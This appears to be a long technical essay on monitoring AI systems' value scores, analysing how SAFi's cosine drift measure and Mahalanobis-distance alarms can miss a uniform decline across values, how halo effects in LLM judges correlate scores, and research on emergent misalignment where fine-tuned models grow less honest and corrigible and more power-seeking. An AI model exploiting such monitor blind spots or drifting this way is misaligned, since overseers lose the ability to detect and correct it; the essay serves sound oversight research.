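Nelson Amaya's SAFi (Self-Alignment Framework Interface), an open-source system for controlling language models while they run, uses cosine similarity to measure changes in value scores. The project is small, with 13 GitHub stars in the January 2026 record from Ecosyste.ms (2025). One language model drafts a response, a separate component approves or rejects it, and another language model scores it on a list of values. A final component does arithmetic on the scores without a language model.

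Amaya's *I Built a Feedback Loop That Coaches LLMs at Runtime Using NumPy* describes how SAFi calculates drift. SAFi multiplies each value's score, which ranges from −1 to 1, by that value's weight to produce a weighted profile, and keeps a running average of these profiles. By default, each update keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new profile. Drift is one minus the cosine similarity between the new profile and the running average before the update. Amaya interprets a drift near 0 as consistent behaviour and a drift near 1 as a significant change.

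The preprint *SAFi* describes a financial assistant with four values. The client's best interest has a weight of 0.4, while prudence, transparency and objectivity have weights of 0.2 each. Suppose the assistant has scored 0.9 on all four for a long time, so its running average is 0.9 times the list of weights. If every score falls to 0.1, the new profile is 0.1 times the same list. The two vectors point in the same direction, so drift is 0. Drift would also be 0 at every step if all four scores fell together gradually from 0.9 to 0.1.

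If transparency alone fell from 0.9 to 0.1, drift would be about 0.06. If the other three values also fell by the same proportion, drift would return to 0, even though the assistant had become worse in three more ways.

If every score is exactly zero, the new profile has zero length and the cosine is undefined. The published code checks for this and returns None, Python's marker for a missing value. The case may be common under the preprint's version of the scoring, which allows only −1, 0 and 1, because any response that is neutral on every value produces it.

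Drift stays at 0 when every score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but if every score then falls another 0.2 points, to −0.1, the new arrow points in exactly the opposite direction and drift jumps to 2, its maximum. Drift would return to 0 after 22 responses at −0.1, because the running average would itself turn negative.

### SAFi's other safeguards

Besides calculating drift, SAFi also combines the weighted scores into an overall score from 1 to 10, which would drop in a uniform decline. Before the next response, SAFi gives the language model a coaching note with the overall score, the drift and the weakest value. In Amaya's example note, a score of 0.21 for justice is "very low", so a note about scores of 0.1 would presumably include a similar warning alongside the drift of 0.00.

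SAFi can also stop or revise a response. According to Amaya's *The Five Faculties*, an article that SAFi's own AI marketing agent wrote and a human editor reviewed, SAFi calculates an aggregate score between 0 and 1 and asks for a rewrite if it falls below 0.5. The article doesn't give the formula for converting scores that run from −1 to 1, so it's unclear whether this check would catch a fall to 0.1. A linear conversion would turn 0.1 into 0.55 and the response would pass, but if SAFi uses the weighted average unconverted, 0.1 is below the threshold and triggers a rewrite.

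The same uncertainty affects the version that Amaya describes in *AI alignment is a systems architecture problem not a prompt problem*, where the operator chooses a threshold on a scale from 1 to 10, such as 5. A linear conversion would turn 0.9 into 9.55 and 0.1 into 5.95. Anyone watching the overall score would notice such a fall, but the score wouldn't cross the threshold of 5 until the average value score dropped below about −0.11.

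The two descriptions also differ on what happens when the rewritten response scores too low. In *The Five Faculties*, SAFi sends the best available draft and records its low score, unless the problem is a critical ethical violation. In the other post, SAFi sends the user a prepared message instead of the response.

*The Five Faculties* also describes a hard limit, under which SAFi blocks a response without attempting a rewrite if it scores −1.0 or below on any value the operator has marked as non-negotiable. This protects against an extreme failure on one value, but a response that falls to 0.1 on every value is still well above the limit. The preprint's explicit rules, such as a ban on recommending a particular stock, wouldn't necessarily help either, because a response can become less prudent, transparent and objective without breaking them.

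So SAFi records a uniform decline and, depending on the conversion, may act on it. But the claim in *The Five Faculties* that drift helps operators detect "gradual alignment erosion before it becomes critical" doesn't hold when all the values erode together. Amaya's published evidence doesn't test this claim. In the preprint's benchmark, SAFi made the expected decision to approve or block a response in 197 of 200 cases, while a language model working alone did so in 85 of 100 cases in one role and 91 of 100 in another. That is good evidence for the component that approves and blocks responses, but that component doesn't use drift. Amaya also reports 97.9% long-term consistency over 1,600 interactions. If that figure comes from the cosine, a system that had scored 0.1 on every value from the start could have had the same consistency.

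### When ignoring level is useful

Cosine similarity is better suited to detecting a change in a system's priorities. Suppose a new version of the model in the running example is kinder but less frank. Care rises by 0.8 and honesty falls by 0.8, so the average stays at 3.8. Suppose that, separately, the operator switches to a stricter judge that marks every score 0.4 lower. The Euclidean distances are similar, at 1.13 for the new model and 0.89 for the new judge. The cosine distances are about 0.009 and 0.00004, so the stricter judge barely affects cosine distance, but the change in priorities still shows up.

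The operator would need large batches to benefit from this, because a cosine distance of 0.009 is only slightly above the noise in the running example. Cosine distance would also hide a real 0.4-point decline on every value as much as it hides the judge's strictness.

Researchers who study human values face a similar choice. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, including power, security and benevolence, and people rate how important each one is to them. Some people rate almost everything highly, so researchers usually centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. This is also the first step in calculating a Pearson correlation between profiles.

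Schwartz centres ratings partly to correct for differences in how people use the scale, and partly because he argues that "it is the tradeoffs between relevant values that influence behavior and attitudes" (quoted in Borg and Bardi, 2016, *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*). Someone who rates both security and adventure highly still has to choose between a safe job and a risky one, and the relative ratings may predict that choice better than the absolute ones.

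Evidence also suggests that a person's average rating can reflect their answering habits. Borg and Bardi cite earlier work on personality questionnaires completed by people with little formal education. The expected five personality factors appeared clearly only after researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their answers.

Borg and Bardi nevertheless found that the discarded average carries information. In a survey of 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, people with higher average value ratings were more likely to feel positive about themselves (a correlation of 0.24), have a sense of direction in life (0.22) and be optimistic (0.21). The average correlated more weakly, between 0.07 and 0.11, with religiousness, attendance at religious services and how often people met their friends. Borg and Bardi suggest that the average partly measures how much values guide a person's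 life.

These correlations are small, and a habit of agreeing could explain some of them, since the questions about optimism and self-regard also asked people how much they agreed with a statement. That habit is a less convincing explanation for the correlations with energy (0.17) and health (0.14), because those answers described frequency or quality.

Centring also changed the correlations for individual values. The correlation between valuing self-direction and having a sense of direction fell from 0.23 to 0.11, and the correlation between good health and valuing tradition went from −0.10 to −0.22. A centred rating for tradition measures how highly a person rated it relative to everything else, so the −0.22 partly reflects those other ratings. Borg and Bardi conclude that routinely discarding the average is premature, but they leave open whether researchers should centre in any given case.

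*Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* reviews the same debate and lists several explanations for the part of the ratings that centring removes, including response style, the wish to look good and a person's overall level of motivation. Researchers have not shown that any one of these explains all of it. The review finds that both centring and not centring can bias the results. In its simulation, centring tended to increase the bias when the parts of the ratings specific to each value were positively correlated with one another or with a shared factor.

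The argument for centring is weaker for value scores than for ratings of importance. A person can't put every value first, so it makes sense to treat ratings of importance as priorities. But a system can become less honest, less careful and less fair at the same time, and its users would be worse off even if its priorities stayed the same.

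## Why ratings of the same output rise and fall together

The false-alarm rates and power calculated so far assume independent noise, but ratings of the same output usually rise and fall together. Why they do so matters because Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to changes that the scores usually share, which can include a uniform decline.

### Three explanations for one correlation

The simplest explanation is that some outputs really are better across the criteria. If a system misunderstands a request, its answer may be inaccurate, careless and unfair at once. Another explanation is that the criteria overlap in meaning. For example, hiding a risk from a user is both dishonest and careless. Finally, the scores may reflect a halo effect, in which the judge's overall impression of the answer influences each score.

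A table of correlations can't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose honesty and care in the running example correlate at 0.6. Each score has a variance of 0.25, so a shared component with a variance of 0.15 would produce this correlation. That component could be real quality, overlapping meaning, halo or any mixture whose variances add to 0.15. Factor analysis, which describes many correlated scores with a few underlying variables, can't separate these explanations either, because it starts from the same correlations.

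The explanations have different consequences for an operator. If the halo effect is strong, one change that the judge dislikes can lower all five scores, so a single failure looks like a uniform decline. But if a system becomes less honest while staying fluent and polite, the judge's good impression may keep the honesty score from falling.

One way to check for halo is to correlate the first judge's honesty scores with a second judge's care scores for the same outputs. An impression that only the first judge has can't contribute to this correlation, so a much lower correlation than the one between the first judge's own honesty and care scores would suggest halo.

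This check fails if both judges have the same impression, and language models often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models with Jev, a cheaper model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

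Another method is to edit one quality of an answer and see which scores move. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) did this with one model's answers. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious tone but keeping the facts lowered the model's score by 96%, while making one important fact in each answer wrong lowered it by only 13%. These are drops in the overall score, so they show how heavily the judge weighs tone, but not whether it also gives a rude answer a lower mark for correctness. Repeating the experiment with separate scores for tone and correctness would test for halo directly.

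*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares experts, crowd workers and two language models that scored the same summaries on four criteria. The crowd workers' scores on the four criteria rose and fell almost together, while the experts and both models separated the criteria much more sharply. Since everyone rated the same summaries, real differences in quality can't explain why the crowd workers' scores were more closely linked. The crowd workers either let an overall impression guide them or took the four criteria to mean much the same thing.

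### Human ratings in HelpSteer2

In people's ratings, correlations can differ considerably between criteria. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people rate AI and human answers on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. At least three people rated each of the 21,362 answers in the final dataset.

| Attribute | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between raters |
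|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.943 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.498 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.181 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.060 | 0.55 |

The raters clearly didn't give each answer the same mark for everything. Their marks for helpfulness and correctness nearly coincide, partly because the two words overlap in meaning, since a wrong answer seldom helps anyone.

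The raters probably added to the observed correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness. If a rater's errors on the two attributes were independent, disagreement between raters would limit the correlation between individual ratings to about 0.79, even if the attributes were identical. For averages of three raters, the limit would be about 0.92. (This treats the agreement statistic, a weighted kappa, as a measure of reliability, which is only approximately right.) The observed correlation is higher than either limit, so some raters' errors probably affected both scores. Halo would have this effect, but so would severity, because a strict rater marks both attributes down.

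Wang and colleagues attribute the lower figure for coherence to the models used for HelpSteer2 being almost always coherent, because an attribute that hardly varies can't predict much. In their earlier dataset, HelpSteer, which used weaker models, coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.635.

An operator who estimates correlations while a system is working well faces the same problem. Coherence may look almost unrelated to helpfulness only because no answer has been incoherent yet. If the system started producing garbled text, both scores could fall together.

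### Correlations across models and across responses

Much higher correlations appear in work on language models as judges. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. Their four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. For each question, each judge compared a model's answer with one from the baseline, GPT-4. It rated the difference on a five-point scale for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

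Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlations between criteria, which compare the order of scores rather than their sizes, were above 0.93 for most pairs. Feuer and colleagues call this "factor collapse" and conclude that the supposedly distinct criteria behave interchangeably.

Conciseness and safety were exceptions. The judges separated conciseness from the other criteria but largely ignored it in their overall verdicts. Some judges scored safety less consistently from question to question, and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave no usable safety score in 33% of cases.

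These correlations have different implications for an alarm depending on whether they compare individual responses or whole models. Feuer and colleagues don't say which, but they probably compare models. Their reliability formulas treat the questions as items on a test, which makes the models the test-takers. Individual verdicts were also very noisy. The five criterion scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it answered without reasoning first. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of this noise and leaves the differences between models.

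If the correlations are across models, each one rests on about a dozen points. The 12 models range from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that performs poorly on nearly all tasks. High correlations are unsurprising when the models differ this much. Ranking the 12 models by average honesty could give the same order as ranking them by average care, for a rank correlation of 1, even if each model's honest answers were no more caring than its dishonest ones.

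An alarm usually monitors one system, so the operator needs the correlations between scores across that system's outputs. Averaging scores over a batch of *m* independent outputs divides every variance and covariance by *m*, so the correlations stay the same. They can rise if the mix of requests changes between batches, because a batch of hard requests may lower every score.

The 2024 study gives a view of individual judgements on the same five criteria. Feuer and colleagues applied factor analysis to 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on Arena-Hard Auto and found three factors that together accounted for 64% of the variance. Each criterion has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related. Multiplying two criteria's loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation that the factors imply:

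| | Correctness | Completeness | Style | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.85 | | | |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.90 | | |
| Safety | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | |
| Conciseness | −0.03 | −0.28 | −0.29 | −0.03 |

Correctness, completeness and style still rise and fall together, but safety barely moves with them. The three factors account for only 4% of the variance in safety scores, compared with more than 99% for correctness. Yet safety had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the overall score in what appears to be a comparison across models in the same study. An operator who used that correlation to predict how safety scores vary within one system could be badly wrong.

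The judge's instructions deliberately include one overlap, a sentence stating that short answers typically score higher on correctness, which is repeated for conciseness. But the implied correlation between those two criteria is about zero. Reading a rubric for overlaps is worthwhile, but it doesn't reliably predict which scores will move together.

Feuer and colleagues infer that the safety score measures something almost independent of the other criteria. They report that most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, so the scores may also have varied too little to correlate with anything.

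Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six language models to judge answers to requests such as those for financial advice, in English and five other languages. In an extreme case, GPT-4o-mini gave the same safety verdict every time, and a constant score has no correlation with anything. Claude Haiku 4.5, judging the same answers in English, rated most of them unsafe. A low correlation for safety may therefore reflect the judge and the questions as much as safety itself.

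### Scoring one criterion at a time

If halo arises because the judge gives all the scores together, asking for each score in a separate call should reduce it. The best direct evidence comes from student essays, where *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that separate calls roughly halved a measure of halo.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call keeps the judge from seeing the score it gave for another, but it can still form a similar impression each time it reads the answer. For example, the charm of an inaccurate reply can raise its accuracy score even when the judge rates accuracy in a separate call.

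Feuer and colleagues also tested correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They conclude that scoring everything at once did not cause the problems they found. This is reasonable for rankings, but it doesn't establish how large the halo effect was. Rankings could be stable because some models are better on all the criteria, or because the judge's overall impression still affects its scores when it rates each criterion separately.

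Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods on a larger scale. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each judge 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. The texts included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. The researchers then compared the verdicts with human labels from nine datasets.

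The two methods were about equally accurate for 16 of the 27 combinations of judge and dataset, with any difference probably under five percentage points. Four combinations showed a clear difference and seven were inconclusive. The largest gains came from using the whole rubric, which raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1 on essays by people learning English. Separate calls were more accurate for Luna on long answers to general questions, by 5.3 points, and for Gemini on a sample from HelpSteer2, by 4.5.

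The choice of method still affected individual verdicts. Switching between the two methods changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Some of these changes were random, because repeating the same whole-rubric request on a sample of the texts changed between 7% and 14% of verdicts. On that sample, switching methods changed more verdicts than repeating the request did for all three judges.

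None of this shows whether separate calls reduced halo. A judge's accuracy can stay the same while its errors become less correlated across criteria, and the human labels may also contain halo. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare how strongly the judge's errors correlate across criteria under each method.

Separate calls also cost more. Rao and Callison-Burch needed about five times as many requests, but the cost rose by a factor of only 1.8 for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 for DeepSeek. An operator could therefore afford to score a sample of outputs both ways. If the correlations fell sharply with separate calls, halo would be a likely reason. If they didn't, real quality, overlapping criteria and a persistent impression would all remain possible explanations.

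### Whether real declines follow the shared direction

Outputs vary from day to day mostly because requests differ in difficulty. A system may deteriorate for another reason, such as new training data, and this can change the scores in a different pattern. Even a perfect explanation of everyday correlations would therefore not show how a system gets worse.

Weaker models in the Arena-Hard studies tended to be less correct, less complete and worse in style, so replacing a model with a much weaker one would probably lower all three scores. Other changes are less uniform. For example, the stronger Claude model in *HearsayBench* had a slightly worse harm score. From HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, average coherence rose by 0.34 and helpfulness by only 0.08, although the prompts and raters changed as well as the models.

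Harmful fine-tuning might seem more likely to produce a uniform decline. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice or insecure code can start giving dangerous answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tracked this process in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, 2026). They measured the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, rather than a judge's value scores for their outputs.

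The researchers gave the model instructions that encouraged or discouraged each of seven traits, including honesty and harmlessness. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of instructions defined a direction for each trait. During fine-tuning, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activations had moved in each direction, which gave a profile of seven changes.

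They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the profiles varied most. This direction accounted for 78.6% of the variation across 48 training runs. Along it, harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) fell, while power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence rose. If the scales for the last three traits are reversed so that higher is better, all seven scores fall together.

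The traits decline by different amounts, however. Harmlessness moves about twice as far as honesty and nearly three times as far as corrigibility. The direction has a cosine of about 0.93 with an equal decline in all seven traits, so about 86% of the squared length of any movement along it comes from a decline shared equally by all seven, and the rest comes from differences between them.

Some of the shared movement comes from overlap between the trait directions. When Nghiem and colleagues adjusted for this overlap, the main direction's share of the variation fell from 78.6% to 56.9% for the four models combined. Within individual models it stayed between 67% and 98%, so overlap does not explain all of the shared movement.

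Movement along the main direction did not always mean that a model had become dangerous. In two of the four models, harmless training on mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but not as far. Two runs of one model moved equally far along this direction, but 4% of answers were misaligned after one run and 29% after the other. The two runs also differed in the rest of their seven-trait profiles.

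The full profile of seven traits was therefore a better basis for an alarm than a single distance. Nghiem and colleagues trained monitors to predict the rate of misaligned answers and tested them on 468 saved versions of the models, 217 of them dangerous. A monitor that used only the distance along the main direction missed 18.9% of the dangerous versions, and one that used the Euclidean length of the whole change in activations missed 24.0%. A monitor that used all seven traits missed 1.8% and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe versions.

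It is less certain that the direction itself is general. Nghiem and colleagues mainly used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the activations still moved in nearly the same direction on dangerous data. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a different result, obtained by Drake and Eberstadt, who trained a model with 32 billion parameters on insecure code. Low-rank adaptation moved the model along a direction associated with a misaligned persona, while full training on the same data did not. The two groups measured different directions in models of different sizes, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but harmful training evidently does not always have the same internal effect.

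Activations also can't show how value scores would change. A model's internal measure of honesty could fall without any change that a judge notices, or one visible fault could lower all of a judge's scores through the halo effect. Nghiem and colleagues checked their monitor against ratings of the models' answers to 140 prompts covering seven traits, and it agreed with those ratings on which versions were dangerous in 96.4% of cases. But that check used a combined safety score, which can't show whether the seven traits fell together. A direct test would require publishing the separate scores from before and after the harmful training, ideally with each trait rated in its own call to reduce the halo effect.

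## Mahalanobis distance discounts the changes that ratings usually share

An operator who knows how the scores normally vary together can account for this with Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis published in 1936. It compares each change with how much the scores normally vary in the same direction, so a fall of 0.8 counts for much less if such falls happen every week than if they are rare.

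Mahalanobis distance uses the *covariance matrix* to account for normal variation. The matrix has a row and a column for each score, with variances on the diagonal and covariances everywhere else. The covariance of two scores is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. In the running example, every score has a standard deviation of 0.5, so every variance is 0.25. If every pair of scores correlates at 0.9, every covariance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.225.

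Let Σ be the covariance matrix, *b* the baseline profile and *x* the new one. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

*M*² = (*x* − *b*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *b*)

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The formula is easier to follow in terms of *principal directions*. These are perpendicular directions, as many as there are scores, along which the profile's normal movements are uncorrelated with one another. Any change splits into one part along each of them. If *y*ᵢ is the part along direction *i* and λᵢ is the normal variance in that direction, then

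*M*² = *y*₁²/λ₁ + *y*₂²/λ₂ + … + *y*ₙ²/λₙ

Because of this division, converting the honesty scores to a scale from 0 to 100 does not change the distance, and a change of a given size counts least in the direction in which the scores normally vary most. When ratings rise and fall together, a uniform decline follows that direction.

### Two scores that nearly coincide

Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 correlate at 0.943. If each score is measured in its own standard deviations, the variance is 1 + 0.943 = 1.943 along the principal direction in which both scores move together, and 1 − 0.943 = 0.057 along the one in which they move by equal amounts in opposite directions.

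If both scores fall by one standard deviation, the squared Euclidean distance is 2. The change lies entirely in the first direction, so *M*² is 2/1.943, or 1.03. If one score rises by one standard deviation and the other falls by one, the squared Euclidean distance is still 2, but *M*² is 2/0.057, or 35.1.

If helpfulness falls by one standard deviation and correctness doesn't change, *M*² is 9.03. If correctness also falls by one standard deviation, the system is worse, but *M*² drops to 1.03. This is reasonable for a measure of how unusual a profile is, because answers in this dataset are often both less helpful and less correct, but rarely less helpful and just as correct.

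*Hotelling's test for highly correlated data* (Bubeliny, 2010) describes the same effect in genetics, where researchers test whether a set of genes is more active in one group of people than in another. Gene activity levels often correlate strongly. If two genes correlate at 0.9, a one-unit shift in one gene is as easy to detect as a 2.24-unit shift in each gene in the same direction, or a 0.51-unit shift in each in opposite directions.

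### Any number of equally correlated scores

Suppose *n* scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is the total of the entries in the covariance matrix, which contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². These add up to *n*σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

In the shared direction, all the scores change by the same amount. A profile's position along it is the sum of the scores divided by √*n*, so the variance in that direction is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). The other *n* − 1 directions split the rest of the variance equally, so each has σ²(1 − ρ).

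If every score falls by δ, the squared length of the change is *n*δ² and all of it lies in the shared direction. Dividing by the variance there gives

*M*² = *n*δ² / (σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

In the running example, *n* is 5, δ is 0.8 and σ² is 0.25. With ρ at 0.9, the variance is 1.15 in the shared direction and 0.025 in each of the others. The equal decline has a squared length of 3.2, all in the shared direction, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 3.2/1.15, or 2.78. The single collapse has the same squared length, but 0.64 of it lies in the shared direction and 2.56 lies in the others. Its squared distance is therefore 0.64/1.15 + 2.56/0.025, or 103.

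If the scores are normally distributed and the system has not changed, *M*² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per score. A false-alarm rate of 5% is common in significance tests, though much laxer than the 0.27% of a control chart. With five scores, it gives a limit of 11.07. *M*² is far above this limit for the single collapse and far below it for the equal decline. The next table gives *M*² for all five changes at several correlations.

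| Change | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal decline | 64.0 | 12.8 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Proportional decline | 57.8 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Single collapse | 21.3 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 26.4 | 103.0 |
| Equal improvement | 64.0 | 12.8 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Compensated fall | 10.7 | 12.8 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 128.0 |

With no correlation, the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance in units of the standard deviation, and the equal decline exceeds the limit. A correlation of 0.04 is enough to bring it below the limit. With a correlation of 0.9, every score would have to fall by about 1.6 points, twice as much as in the example, to reach the limit.

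The proportional decline is slightly smaller than the equal decline, but its Mahalanobis distance is slightly larger when the correlation is 0.9. It lowers privacy slightly more than autonomy, and this unevenness accounts for 0.016 of its squared length of 2.904. Because the scores almost never move apart at that correlation, the 0.016 contributes a fifth of *M*².

A decline can also become harder to detect as it spreads. Suppose five scores, including honesty, all correlate with one another at 0.9. Honesty falls by 0.8, and then the other four scores fall by 0.8 one after another.

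| Scores that have fallen by 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M*² | 20.6 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |

An alarm with a limit of 11.07 would fire for any of the first four profiles but stop once the last score fell. Bubeliny shows that, in general, the squared distance peaks when about half of the scores have shifted, unless the correlation is very small. If the correlation is above 0.5, a shift in one score gives a larger distance than the same shift in every score, however many scores there are. In simulations with 10, 15 and 25 genes, the test statistic followed the predicted pattern.

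Adding more values to the rubric doesn't help as it did with independent noise, because scores that correlate at 0.9 mostly repeat the same evidence. With 20 values instead of 5, the squared distance for the equal decline rises only from 2.78 to 2.83, and it cannot exceed δ²/(ρσ²), or 2.84, however many values are added. The limit for flagging a change rises from 11.07 to 31.4.

### Hotelling's T² and Rao's paradox

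The American statistician Harold Hotelling introduced the significance test based on this distance in 1931, slightly before the distance itself was introduced. His statistic, T², extends the ordinary *t*-test to several measurements at once. For a batch of *N* profiles, T² is *N* times the squared Mahalanobis distance between their average and the baseline, using a covariance matrix estimated from the data.

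Another property of T² helps explain why it reacts so weakly to a uniform decline. Suppose an operator combines the five scores into one number, using any set of weights, and measures how many standard deviations that number has moved. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the square of the largest movement that any set of weights can produce. For the single collapse, the combination that moves the most is honesty minus about a quarter of each of the other scores, which has moved by about 10 standard deviations. For the equal decline, it is the plain average.

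The average falls by 0.8 and, with correlations of 0.9, has a standard deviation of 0.48, so it has fallen by 1.67 standard deviations. The square of 1.67 is 2.78, the same as *M*². An operator who tests only the average, and only for a fall, needs 1.645 standard deviations for a false-alarm rate of 5%, so this decline just passes. The Mahalanobis alarm extracts exactly the same evidence from the scores but demands much more of it, because it also has to allow for every other combination that could have moved by chance, in either direction. (One-sided versions of T² remove part of this burden.)

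The contradiction is sharper if every score falls by a full point. Each score is then 2 standard deviations below its baseline, which is significant on its own at the 5% level in a two-sided test. But the squared distance is only 4.35, so the joint test is not significant. Michael Healy discussed this situation in 1969 under the name Rao's paradox, after the statistician C. R. Rao.

Conversely, the distance can be large when each rating changes little. If honesty falls by 0.4 and care rises by 0.4, each moves by less than one standard deviation, but the squared distance is 12.8, which triggers the alarm.

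The University of Geneva's *Post-hoc paradoxes* (2025), a note by the statistician Ben Meuleman, explains both results with a drawing of two scores. Separate tests accept any pair of scores inside a square, while the joint test accepts any pair inside an ellipse. The tests disagree about any point that lies inside only one of the shapes, and the shapes generally overlap less as the correlation between the scores gets stronger. Meuleman points out that this isn't really a paradox, since the theory predicts exactly when the tests will disagree, but an operator still has to decide which test to act on.

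### Lost power rather than blindness

Mahalanobis distance reacts strongly when one score collapses but weakly when all scores fall equally, so using it involves a tradeoff. The next table compares three alarms in the running example, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The third monitors the average score and fires only when it falls.

| Alarm | Equal decline, ρ = 0 | Equal decline, ρ = 0.9 | Single collapse, ρ = 0 | Single collapse, ρ = 0.9 |
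|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 80% | 39% | 80% | 33% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80% | 21% | 80% | almost 100% |
| Average score | 97% | 51% | 48% | 18% |

An operator who switches from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance because the scores correlate strongly loses about half of the power to detect the equal decline, but becomes almost certain to detect the collapse of a single value. The switch is an excellent choice for someone who mainly fears that a system will lose one value while keeping the others.

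Much of the loss of power is also unavoidable. In this example, the average score is the most powerful test for an equal decline in all scores at a given false-alarm rate, yet its power still falls from 97% to 51% when the correlation rises to 0.9. At that correlation, an unchanged system's scores vary together so much that their average falls by 0.8 or more in about one profile in 21, compared with about one in 5,800 if the noise were independent. The decline is therefore less unusual when scores are correlated, and the Mahalanobis distance correctly reflects this.

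A common change can still matter more than a rare one. The covariance matrix records how the scores moved together in the past, not how those movements affected users. If every score regularly drops by 0.8 on bad days, users get worse answers on those days, and a system that starts scoring that low every day has deteriorated badly.

More data fixes the alarm's low power. If the operator averages ten profiles with independent noise, every variance and covariance falls to a tenth, so the squared distance of any given change is ten times as large. The equal decline then has a squared distance of 27.8, well above the limit of 11.07, and the alarm detects it about 99% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes five profiles with the Mahalanobis alarm and three with the average score. Averaging more profiles does not help cosine similarity detect a proportional decline, because the cosine distance stays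 at zero.

The ten profiles have to vary independently. If they all come from a day when requests were unusually hard, all ten may be low for the same reason, and averaging them removes little of that shared drop.

Mahalanobis distance doesn't always discount uniform declines. Scores correlate negatively when values trade off, for instance when franker answers are usually less kind. The correlations among *n* scores can't all be below −1/(*n* − 1), because the variance of their sum would be negative, so for five scores the minimum is −0.25. If every correlation is −0.2, the scores vary least in the shared direction. The equal decline then has a squared distance of 64, three times that of the single collapse, because scores that normally offset one another have all fallen at once.

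Fewer scores can sometimes give a more powerful test. *On the feasibility of parsimonious variable selection for Hotelling's T²-test* (2019) compares T² on a full set of variables with T² on only one or two of them. One case has four equally correlated variables, six observations and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If all four variables shift by the same large amount, some test on two of them has more power than the full test at any correlation above −0.279. That is nearly the whole possible range, since the correlation can't go below −0.333. The full test has to estimate all the variances and correlations from only six observations, so the advantage would shrink with more data. The paper calls for a much more comprehensive study.

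### Why detectors of unfamiliar images benefit

Mahalanobis distance became popular in machine learning as a way to recognise pictures unlike anything in an image classifier's training data, and it suits that purpose well. Classifiers often give confident answers about such pictures. In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed measuring the Mahalanobis distance between a picture's features, the list of numbers that the classifier computes just before its answer, and the average features of the nearest class.

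Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied which directions make the method work. Their classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. Each image had 512 features, which gave 512 principal directions. They computed one sum over the nine directions with the largest variance and another over the remaining 503. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability, expressed as a percentage, that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher distance than a random familiar one.

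| Distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 directions | 93.92 |
| 503 directions with the smallest variance | 94.05 |
| 9 directions with the largest variance | 88.09 |
| Euclidean | 89.33 |

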